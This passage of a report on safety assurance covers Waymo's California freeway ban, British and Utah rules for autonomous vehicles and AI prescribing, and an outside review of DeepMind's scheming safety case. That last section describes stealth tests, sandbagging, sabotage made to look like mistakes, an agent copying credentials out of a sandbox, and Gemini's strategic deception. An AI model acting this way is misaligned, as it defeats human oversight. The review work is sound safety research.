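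In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman makes the broader objection that people also care about particular concentrations of risk, such as negligent driving or a shift of risk from one group to another. A fleet could injure fewer people overall and still behave unacceptably around fire engines or roadworks.

### California's freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The DMV banned the company from the state's freeways on 11 November and announced the decision six days later. The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier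 corrective actions and restrictions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

Waymo replied that the incidents near the Highway 101 closure had caused no collisions or injuries. It also stopped freeway rides elsewhere while it evaluated its performance. Freeways had been open to its cars in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that this was the second time in 2026 that the company had halted freeway rides in California over safety.

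The ban is consistent with Waymo's good injury record, because that record excludes freeways. Miles would be a poor measure of this hazard anyway, since a car can drive thousands without meeting a closure, so it would make more sense to count closures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car wrongly enters no more than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake, in a realistic mixture of layouts, lighting and weather. Simulation could supply many of them, provided the simulated cones and barriers look enough like real ones to the sensors.

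The number of cars also matters, because cars with the same software may all misread a row of cones in the same way, which is a common-cause failure. When a human driver misreads the cones, the driver behind may notice the mistake. Waymo could reduce the danger by having the first car that meets an unmapped closure warn the others, but only if that car recognises the closure.

Defining a domain also lets a regulator withdraw only part of a company's authority to drive. California barred Waymo from freeways but left its other permissions in place. The order covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Paoletto reports that Waymo said it was working with the DMV and other state officials to resume freeway driving.

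### Who gives permission in California and Britain

In California, the DMV approves the domain and map that a company proposes and can restrict them later, while the state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers. The commission has authorised Waymo as a charter carrier, the legal category for such services. A company therefore needs approval from both bodies to run a taxi service, but the DMV could impose the freeway ban by itself.

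Britain chose a national system in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The transport secretary authorises a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally in the places and circumstances its developer intends. Each authorised vehicle must have a company that is responsible for how it drives, and a service with nobody ready to take over the driving also needs a licensed operator. The Act makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information or give false information, which addresses the conduct that ended Cruise's permit.

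The Act also requires the government's safety principles to aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol was a factor in 41 per cent of fatal US crashes. Waymo's 82 per cent figure is relative to all human drivers, so it does not directly show that its cars meet the British standard. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average, Waymo's cars would still have about 64 per cent fewer than careful drivers. The true fraction is unknown, because nobody records how many miles careful people drive.

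European Union rules use a similar phrase, a "competent and carefully driven manual vehicle". *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) raises the problem of turning this phrase into numbers that a test can check. Waymo's model of an attentive driver is one option, since engineers can run it through the same simulated conflict as the car. A British regulator that adopted it would still have to decide how quickly a careful driver brakes, and whether a car that does worse in one kind of conflict could make up for it by doing better in another.

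Britain has much less experience to draw on than California, which is already taking back part of a permit. In June 2025 the British government said it would allow small taxi and bus pilots from spring 2026 and put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, Britain has yet to begin full authorisations.

### Whether general-purpose AI can have a domain

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security company Trail of Bits, wanted to extend the idea beyond cars. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model unless its developer has said where people will use it, because the possible uses, and therefore the risks, are too numerous. Aviation regulators have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle, and she thinks AI assessors should likewise assess the risks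 of each intended use separately.

Khlaaf's domain for an AI system has five parts: the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm could enter or spread (such as training data or an interface), the legally protected groups it might affect, and the assets at risk. Assessors ask what could go wrong in different combinations of these. For the hospital's patching agent, they might combine "night technician", "alert screen" and "infusion pump" and find that a technician could dismiss a warning about a pump in use. Khlaaf acknowledges that estimating the likelihood of such hazards is still an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

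Developers of open-ended models can object that their models have no domain because they are designed for general use. The same model may translate a poem, write a program and discuss a blood test within an hour. A written list of permitted uses would not change this unless the model could recognise a use outside the list. That is harder than it is for a car to recognise fog, because a person who wants help with an attack can describe it as homework. Permitted uses also have no clear boundary like the edge of a car's map, because a forbidden request and a permitted one may differ by a few words.

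This objection is strong against a model that only answers questions, where the harm may lie in the answer itself, but weaker against an agent. The hospital can't control every sentence its agent will read, but it can control which machines the agent's credentials give access to, which tools it can call, and how many restarts it may perform in an hour and when. Software outside the model can enforce these limits even when the model misunderstands its situation. A car's domain likewise includes conditions engineers can't control, such as what a pedestrian does, and conditions they can, such as whether the car accepts a trip to the freeway.

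A bounded agent is also easier to test. If it may patch only twelve types of device, the hospital can estimate how often each type will need a patch and test the agent on them in those proportions, much as engineers do with the demands on a reactor's protection system. The hospital could also start with a few devices on one ward and raise the limit as evidence builds up, as Waymo did.

The reply has limits, because permission to run code or send email puts little practical limit on what an agent can do. An assessor could ask for a narrower tool where one would do, such as a command that installs one signed patch instead of general administrator access. Narrower tools make the agent less useful, so a company that sells it as a replacement for a technician may resist.

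An agent also needs a safe way to stop. Switching it off halfway through an update could leave an infusion pump unable to start, while letting it continue could spread a bad patch to the next ward. The right response might be for the agent to finish updating the current device, restore the old software if the new version fails, and touch nothing else until a technician has checked the device. The hospital has to work out and practise this procedure for each type of device, including cases where the agent's record of its latest actions is wrong.

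## AI that prescribes medicine in Utah

Utah has approved several pilots of AI in health care. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) describes four, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla Health and August AI. Under Doctronic's and Nolla's agreements, an AI system prescribes medicine, and doctors check less of its work as the number of patients grows. Doctronic's AI, which started in January 2026, renews medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. Nolla's AI began issuing new acne prescriptions in October, without a doctor's visit, for a fee starting at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

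US states license the people who practise medicine, and software can't hold a licence. Utah gets round this with regulatory mitigation agreements, temporary contracts that relax particular state rules for one company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), cites two sections of the Utah Code. Section 13-72-301 sets up an "Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program", and section 13-72-401 lets the Office grant the agreements. Each pilot runs for twelve months.

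Doctronic signed its contract in October 2025. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division won't act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to the terms. The Office can end the arrangement at any time and for any reason, without first proving harm. Both contracts also state that Utah is not endorsing or approving the technology, so the state permits its use without claiming to have found it safe.

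### What the state knew beforehand

Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of them, and the treatment plans agreed in 99.2 per cent. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the company's own scientists wrote the study and that no one had independently reviewed it by July.

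A larger problem is that the study didn't cover renewals. Diagnosing a sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone who has taken a blood thinner for a year should continue. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that Utah should have demanded refill data before the launch. Nolla's evidence was closer to its task. The company reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its AI's treatment recommendations in real cases, though this too is a developer's figure.

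The Office negotiated Doctronic's agreement with the licensing division. A board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the pilot. Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical licensing board, told Perrone that he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news. In April, 11 of the licensing board's 14 members signed a letter of objection, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They wanted the state to halt the pilot.

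Doctors had more say in the acne pilot. Practising physicians and dermatologists reviewed its design, and Nolla worked with the medical board before the launch, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

### Authority in stages

Both agreements widen the AI's authority according to how many patients it has handled.

| | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: new acne prescriptions |
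|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, reviewed daily |
| A doctor reviews only a sample afterwards | 5–10% each month | A weekly sample |

Other limits apply at every stage. Nolla's AI treats only adults in Utah whose acne is not severe. It works from photographs of the face and structured questions, and it can choose only from treatment plans the company has approved in advance. These plans use only creams or other topical products, so the AI can't prescribe pills.

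Doctronic's operational boundary is much wider. Its original list of medicines had 192 entries, from vitamins to blood thinners, but no controlled substances. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't change the treatment. It checks the patient's identity, examines a photograph of the old label or bottle, and looks for a newer prescription in a national pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If an answer falls outside its guidelines, it must pass the case to a doctor. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can also refer it to a doctor.

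Staging limits how many people a fault can affect before anyone notices it. Slides by the State of Utah use the term "digital residency", after the years in which new doctors practise under supervision. The comparison is useful but too favourable to the software, because a new doctor arrives with a medical degree and remains the same person throughout, while a company can replace an AI model overnight. As with Waymo's cars, one fault in the software can also affect everyone who uses it.

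In both pilots, the published stages depend on the number of patients. Doctronic's proposal also lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score the AI must reach to advance. The Office can still intervene, and Doctronic's pilot was still in its first stage in July. A written threshold would make it harder for a company to argue that a disappointing result was good enough.

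### What a clean record can prove

If Nolla's first 100 patients include no serious error, assessors could be 95 per cent confident that the rate of serious errors is below about 3 per cent, or one in 33 patients. This follows the rule used for reactor software, in which the limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases, provided none has a serious error. After 500 such cases, the limit falls to about 0.6 per cent, or one in 167. If Doctronic's first 1,250 patients also include no serious error, its limit would be about 0.24 per cent.

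These figures might be acceptable for mild mistakes but are poor protection against rare, severe ones. If one patient in 10,000 sent Nolla a photograph of a skin cancer that looked like a spot, and the AI prescribed an acne cream, a sample of 500 patients would have only a 5 per cent chance of including such a case. Ruling out an error rate that high would take about 30,000 cases without an error, the same number as for reactor software.

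Sampling makes such errors even harder to find. If the AI makes three dangerous mistakes in 30,000 prescriptions and doctors review a random tenth of the prescriptions, the sample has a 27 per cent chance of including at least one of the mistakes. Reviewing the riskiest prescriptions more often would help, but only with risks that someone has already thought of.

An overall error rate can also hide a problem with one medicine. If Doctronic's 1,250 patients were spread evenly over 192 medicines, there would be fewer than seven for each. Even ten cases without an error for one blood thinner would be consistent with an error rate of 26 per cent. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the review quotas as applying separately to each group of medicines, which would be better than the single count in the signed proposal.

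The stages also suit acne creams better than blood thinners because a blood thinner can cause serious harm sooner. If a cream irritates a patient's skin, the patient can usually stop using it, so a review the next day is soon enough to limit the harm. A patient with a bleeding ulcer may be in danger within hours of taking a blood thinner, and in Doctronic's last stage, a monthly review might come after the patient has finished a 30-day supply.

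### What the reviewing doctor may miss

The calculation assumes that the reviewing doctor notices every serious error. If the doctor notices only half of them, 100 cases with no errors found put the serious error rate below about 6 per cent instead of 3, and 500 put it below 1.2 per cent. If the doctor can't see a certain kind of error at all, no number of reviews will reveal it.

This is a real possibility, because the doctor may be working from the same incomplete information as the AI. In the skin-cancer example, both would see the same photograph. Some of Doctronic's medicines, including levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests to be used safely. The AI asks whether the patient has had the appropriate tests, but researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine in August found nothing in public documents to show that it can see the results or a doctor's notes. According to Nonalgorithmic,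 they wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had considered this problem in May. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether renewals should depend on access to the patient's health record, and compares the benefits with the information that American doctors usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair, since doctors often renew medicines without speaking to the patient, but it needs a figure for how often those doctors make mistakes. Waymo's safety record, for example, is persuasive because it can be compared with a human crash rate. The pilot's published results don't include an error rate for doctors.

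Doctors may also be reluctant to overrule an AI. In a Brown University study, 652 adults considered a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the brain. With no AI involved, 56 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 73 per cent when an AI had flagged the bleeding, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). A doctor who expects this reaction has a legal reason to go along with the AI. One remedy is to have doctors make their own decision before they see the AI's.

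A review of the prescription also can't show what happened to the patient afterwards. Doctronic must tell the state about any harm it learns of, but a patient who has a bad reaction may go to an emergency department that never contacts the company.

### Results from the renewal pilot

About three months after the pilot launched, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The page adds that Doctronic had graded the cases in which its AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and had rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". The Office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, though it had heard that patients valued help in several languages and at any hour.

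Less reassuring figures came out in October, when the radio station KUER published data that Doctronic had given the state. Between January and September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. The company reports 97 per cent agreement with doctors and no adverse events. But in each of 13 renewals that doctors reviewed, two physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. That is about one in 180 if doctors reviewed all 2,317 requests, or more than one in 50 if they reviewed only those the AI completed. The data don't show that anyone was harmed, but all 13 cases could fall within the 3 per cent in which doctors and the AI disagreed. Ten volunteer clinicians are now examining the figures for the state.

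The low completion rate fits the view of Zach Boyd, who heads the Office, that the AI has been too cautious and has passed uncontroversial cases to doctors. Caution protects patients, but it also means the AI has completed mostly the easier cases. If Doctronic relaxes its rules to let the AI complete more requests, the earlier agreement rate will be weak evidence of how well it handles the harder ones. Even with the same list of medicines, the AI would gain authority, much as the 737 MAX's flight software did when Boeing expanded the conditions in which it could act.

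Outside security testers also examined Doctronic's AI and found potential weaknesses that a malicious user could exploit. The Office concluded that the safeguards make harm to "typical users" unlikely and that hard limits prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances. But a person trying to deceive the AI isn't a typical user, and some medicines that aren't controlled substances are dangerous when misused. The Office's summary doesn't indicate how serious the weaknesses were or whether Doctronic has fixed them.

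### Doctors, supporters and liability

The American Medical Association has warned that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes". Smith makes the same point, saying he often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months. He was particularly worried about blood thinners. The state has since removed several medicines from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

Supporters answer that delay harms patients too. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. People who can't get a renewal may stop taking a medicine they need. This is a strong argument for trying the technology, but the pilot has to show that it reaches those people and that they take their medicine more reliably.

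The Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI, attributes the opposition mainly to doctors' economic fears. Its *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for other states, compares AI with nurse practitioners, who also gained authority through supervised practice. But the bill would require a supermajority vote for any rule restricting what AI may do. Granting authority in stages is only safe if a regulator can reverse a stage quickly, as Utah can by ending its agreements. The supermajority requirement would make that harder.

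Doctronic's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, but its terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration, according to the JAMA Internal Medicine article. The licensing division won't discipline a doctor whose only role in a renewal was being the named prescriber. Utah was stricter with Nolla, whose newer contract bars it from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical or medical harm. The contract also provides for outside auditors, whom the Office vets.

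On 24 November the Office published a draft law that would go further. Review would count as "meaningful" only if a licensed clinician with enough time and information judged each output for the individual patient before it took effect. Checking a sample or reviewing prescriptions afterwards would not count. Under this definition, both pilots lose meaningful review after their first stage. The draft would still allow such systems under a mitigation agreement, but no agreement could waive malpractice liability, and patients could sue the developer as they would a doctor.

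### When the AI changes after approval

Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether its AI is a medical device that needs review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA told Perrone in July that it had not authorised any AI chatbot. Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked for permission.

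The FDA has a procedure for planned changes to the AI devices it does authorise. Since 2022, federal law has let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks each could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of an AI that finds bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new scanner, provided the retrained AI still finds 95 per cent of the bleeds in a fixed set of test images. The maker couldn't use the plan to add tumour diagnosis, because that would be a new use.

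Utah's agreements control some changes but are less specific about changes to the software. Nolla can't offer a service outside its proposal unless all the parties sign an amendment. Doctronic promises in its proposal to update its AI regularly and use clinical results in training, but its review stages count patients regardless of which version of the AI treated them. The 1,250 reviewed cases could therefore come from several versions, and the newest might have handled only a few. Britain's nuclear regulator would restart the count after a correction. A more practical rule for a medical AI that changes often might be to require advance approval again for a set number of patients whenever the company replaces the model or relaxes the rules for calling a doctor.

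## Google DeepMind's safety case and its outside review

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Doctors can check an AI that prescribes medicine by counting its mistakes, but this works less well for a model that schemes because it may behave well whenever it expects a check. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong and colleagues concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model, was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming.

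Google had already released the model to the public by then. Fortune (2025) reported that the release, in late March, came without a safety report, which critics called a breach of Google's promises to governments. The safety case covers use of the model inside the company, so it was not the missing report. Its analysis may also be older than the paper.

In April 2026 a team of six outsiders led by Stephen Barrett, of the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, their review of the case. They found the case clearer than most public justifications for deploying a frontier model, but too incomplete to support a deployment decision.

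### The argument as a tree

Nobody has a reliable way to read a model's aims, so DeepMind assumed the worst. It supposed that the model was misaligned, meaning that it had aims its developer did not intend, and argued that the model still lacked the ability to do severe harm. The argument branches like this:

- The model could not cause severe harm in its deployment, even if it was misaligned.
  - To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need two abilities.
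    - It would need the stealth of the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight stops other people from causing severe harm and would work at least as well on AI.
    - It would need basic situational awareness, because experts agree that it would.
  - The model lacks at least one of these abilities.
    - It lacks the stealth, because it does worse than people on tests that represent real scheming.
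    - It lacks the situational awareness, because it fails tests that a model with this ability would pass.

Stealth is the ability to get around oversight without raising suspicion. Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out and use facts about its own circumstances, such as which settings control it. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names sabotage of code, research and decisions as the three threats behind the argument.

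The logic is valid, since a model that lacks one of two necessary abilities can't do the harm. It is also convenient for the developer, because two uncertain judgements can support a more confident conclusion. If DeepMind was 90 per cent sure that the model lacked the necessary stealth and, independently, 90 per cent sure that it lacked the necessary awareness, it could be 99 per cent sure that the model lacked at least one.

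The reviewers thought that either stealth or situational awareness alone might be enough for a model to do harm. A stealthy model with no awareness of its situation could do harm if its instructions happened to contain the facts it needed. A model with awareness but no stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. If so, DeepMind would have to show that the model lacked both abilities, and its confidence would fall to 81 per cent.

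Even the 99 per cent figure depends on the two sets of tests not failing together. Both could fail from a common cause if the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind listed sandbagging as a limitation but took no measures against it.

### The tests and their results

DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test that Google describes, the model handles customer support tickets. Its score rises with the number it resolves, but it has to follow rules that slow it down. A separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so the model scores best by working out when it can break the rules unnoticed. Other tests cover hiding the traces of an action, getting prohibited text past an automated filter, and influencing people's decisions.

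In a typical awareness test, the model's settings limit how much it can write at once. It can finish a longer task only by noticing the limit and changing its own settings.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly at hiding its traces and evading the filter, and generally failed the awareness tests. The influence tests were less reassuring, because current models swayed people's decisions undetected 35 to 56 per cent of the time. DeepMind had few human scores for comparison and warned readers to take them "with a pinch of salt". It also called its pass marks "somewhat arbitrary".

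### How Assurance 2.0 works

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield and Rushby developed for building and challenging safety cases. Bloomfield was also on the review team, so the team's good opinion of the method partly reflects his own. The method's goal is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

An author begins with a precise claim, divides it into smaller ones, and explains at each division why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. The reviewers found that DeepMind's tree of claims lacked many of these explanations.

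The evidence at the bottom of a safety case also needs an argument, because a test result is only a measurement. An assessor asks how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose that an incapable model would fail DeepMind's tests 95 per cent of the time, and a capable one 5 per cent of the time. A failure is then 19 times as likely from an incapable model, and would raise an assessor's confidence that the model is incapable from 50 per cent to 95 per cent. But if a capable model would fail 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because it is clumsy with the tools or is sandbagging, the same result would raise confidence only to 61 per cent.

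Some arguments recur across systems, so Assurance 2.0 lets authors reuse them as stated theories. A theory describes a method and the conditions under which it works. For example, a theory could be that passing 3,000 tests supports a failure rate below one in 1,000, and its conditions would include that the tests resemble real use. DeepMind cited no such theories, but the reviewers identified an unstated one, that severe harm requires both stealth and awareness, and examined it as "Theory 1".

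The next step is to search the whole tree for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt part of the argument. *Assurance 2.0* treats this search as essential, much as engineers treat a hazard log. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the assessor can disregard a defeater once it is refuted, but if it is sustained, the safety case's author has to change the argument or the system.

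An assessor can also write a counter-case, which for DeepMind's claim would argue that the model could cause severe harm. The reviewers wrote three limited versions, which argue only that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion.

Some doubts will remain. The author must estimate the risk from each and tell the decision-maker, who must explicitly accept it as residual doubt. DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself, including that a model might act faster than people can check it. It still expected the case to hold in the near future, but did not estimate these risks or give a reason for accepting them.

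### What the reviewers found

Each of the six reviewers worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all. Phuong clarified the main claim before they started, and DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports had much more contact with the company. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case also had no power to stop anything, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had been public for a year when their review appeared.

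The first problem was that the paper never defined "severe harm". Elsewhere, DeepMind had described it as harm serious enough to affect humanity significantly and left the exact threshold for society to decide. The claim couldn't be tested without a specific threshold, so the reviewers set their own after looking at New York's AI law and British security guidance. They counted a single incident as severe if it caused more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

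The paper also contained no model of the system, so readers could not tell whether the claim covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and permissions. The reviewers drew their own diagram of eleven components, including the people who assign tasks and approve results. DeepMind's tests had examined essentially one of these, the language model. The other components could supply some of the abilities the model lacked. For example, stored notes from earlier sessions could describe how the company monitors it.

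DeepMind also did not explain who would use the model. "Internal deployment" might mean use by DeepMind's own researchers or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. The possible harm differs greatly between the two.

DeepMind limited the safety case to the model's immediate successors within four months, but named no measurable change that would end it sooner. This is a serious omission because the company was trying to improve some of the same abilities that the case relied on the model lacking. Understanding its situation and planning well make an agent more useful to customers, but also bring it closer to being able to scheme.

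The reviewers could not obtain a hazard analysis either. DeepMind described its three threats in prose, without a hazard log, a target for acceptable risk or an argument that the list was complete. These documents may exist inside the company.

It was also unclear whether anyone had used the case to make a decision. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card cites it, but the September 2025 edition of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* called its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers still judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant it as research. But they acknowledged the ambiguity and wrote that the gaps in the case reflect the whole field.

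The reviewers found that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked the abilities on these particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack them in real use. Nine of the eleven awareness tests checked whether the model would change a settings file to get past an obstacle, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind's claim meaningful support.

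The evidence for human oversight was even weaker. In its diagram, DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" for the premise that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting it. They added that supervising AI differs from supervising an employee, because AI can produce more work than anyone can read and many copies can make the same mistake.

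### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The reviewers base their best-known objection on two accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

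At each company, someone made an ordinary error in a system with privileged access, and the usual controls failed to stop it. Neither case required exceptional stealth. The reviewers concluded that DeepMind had not shown that severe harm requires the stealth of the most skilled humans.

These incidents are relevant to DeepMind's safety case even though they were honest mistakes and the case covers misalignment. DeepMind used the record of human oversight to decide how much stealth a misaligned model would need, and CrowdStrike is part of that record. A reviewer who can miss a dangerous update that an engineer wrote by accident can also miss an identical one that a model wrote on purpose. The outside reviewers also understood that DeepMind had deliberately worded its main claim broadly, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

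A better answer is that the harms were too small. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike's outage passes that threshold, but DeepMind could reasonably deny that it significantly harmed humanity.

DeepMind could also argue that a model can't rely on making many sabotage attempts in the hope that one succeeds. Suppose that code reviewers miss one harmful change in 1,000. A model that submits 1,000 of them has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through, but the reviewers would catch about 999 others and should become suspicious long before the model had submitted them all. To continue, the model would have to make its attempts look like unrelated mistakes. That takes some stealth, and sabotaging a research programme over several months would take more.

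The accidents therefore refute the premise about human oversight as DeepMind worded it, if a loss of a few billion dollars counts as severe. They also suggest that DeepMind set the required level of stealth too high for a single destructive act, but they don't show that a model could carry out a long hidden plan with less. DeepMind could fix much of its argument by specifying the model's access. If the model can't change live systems, and every update goes first to a small number of machines, one bad change can do much less harm. But the case would then depend on controlling the model as well as on its inability to scheme, and the reviewers had already complained that DeepMind mixed the two kinds of argument.

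The reviewers also describe routes to harm that don't require misalignment. In one, a safety researcher tests an agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated, but leaves it with powerful credentials and open internet access. The agent copies some of the credentials to an outside server and continues from there. These routes don't refute a safety case about misalignment, because they are outside its scope, but they mean that a company can't use such a case alone to show that a model is safe to deploy.

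### What did not help, and what Google did next

Two of the reviewers tried the part of Assurance 2.0 that weighs evidence formally, by asking how likely each result would be if the claim were true or false. They found the exercise a valuable discipline, but its outputs "were not directly useful". The probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped too much, so the team reported only verbal grades. In the earlier example, confidence rises to 95 per cent or only 61 per cent depending on how often a capable model would fail, and nobody knows how often that is.

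Much of the later work confirmed what the reviewers had noticed in their first independent readings. Together, those readings had already raised many of the main doubts, and all the reviewers could see that the case was incomplete. They wrote that, with closer contact with the developer, they could have rejected it early and asked for the missing documents. This suggests that a developer willing to answer questions could get a useful first opinion in days.

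The published review includes no reply from DeepMind. Google had meanwhile continued to use the inability argument. In November 2025 it reported that outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, had found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. Google was thus using the argument to help dismiss a specific warning, although it had still not set explicit risk-acceptance criteria for these tests.

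A similar earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges. Google expected the final version to perform about the same. It gave the model 50 attempts at each challenge. By the rule used for reactor software, a model that failed all 50 could still succeed up to 6 per cent of the time. A model in use across a company would get many more attempts, though each failure would also be a chance to catch it.

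Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published six days before the date on the review, made the approach less tentative. It sets a "tracked" level of stealth and situational awareness, above which Google can't rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control. For any model that reaches this level, Google promises to periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company. This addresses part of the reviewers' complaint about internal deployment. However, reaching the tracked level does not by itself require a safety case, which Google reserves for its higher, "critical" levels.

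Google DeepMind has also begun to test whether its models are inclined to scheme, a question the 2025 case left out. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks, set in the company's own research code, that offered an opportunity to scheme. They found no scheming unless the prompts encouraged it or gave the model a hidden goal. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports another set of tests, in which Gemini misbehaved in 2 to 3 per cent of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8 per cent when the software running them did more to provoke misbehaviour. Gemini sometimes recognised that it was in a test and usually then behaved more safely, so the true rate could be higher.

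Such results will matter more as models improve, because an inability argument fails once the model has the ability. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) have since tried using DeepMind's case as one component of a larger argument. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, they imagine a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. Their argument adds a separate part about how the company oversees the code. It also has to deal with timing, for example if the company discovers a problem after it has sold robots containing the code.

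They also want evidence that the person who approves a system understands its safety case. That person would have to explain the argument, predict the effect of a change, and admit what they don't understand. This might have revealed gaps in understanding among the officials who signed off the Nimrod work during a slide presentation. The team has designed tests of this understanding but has not yet tried them on a decision-maker.

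### The critique from safety engineering

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York criticise safety cases for frontier AI more broadly. They don't discuss DeepMind's case, but they find similar faults in the papers that established the approach. Those papers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record is relevant only if AI developers also adopt the methods behind it.

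Their main example is timing. In the established industries, engineers start the safety case during design and maintain it until they retire the system. Most frontier safety cases focus on the moment of deployment and argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe because its designers made careful decisions throughout its development. Tests such as firing birds into the engine only supplement the design work.

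A model's history affects how much anyone should trust its test results, though DeepMind might object that this history is irrelevant if the model truly can't scheme. If training rewarded a model for hiding mistakes, for instance, assessors should worry more about sandbagging. The reviewers of DeepMind's case similarly argued in one of their counter-cases that test scores need support from evidence about how the company controls changes, protects its testing software and resists commercial pressure.

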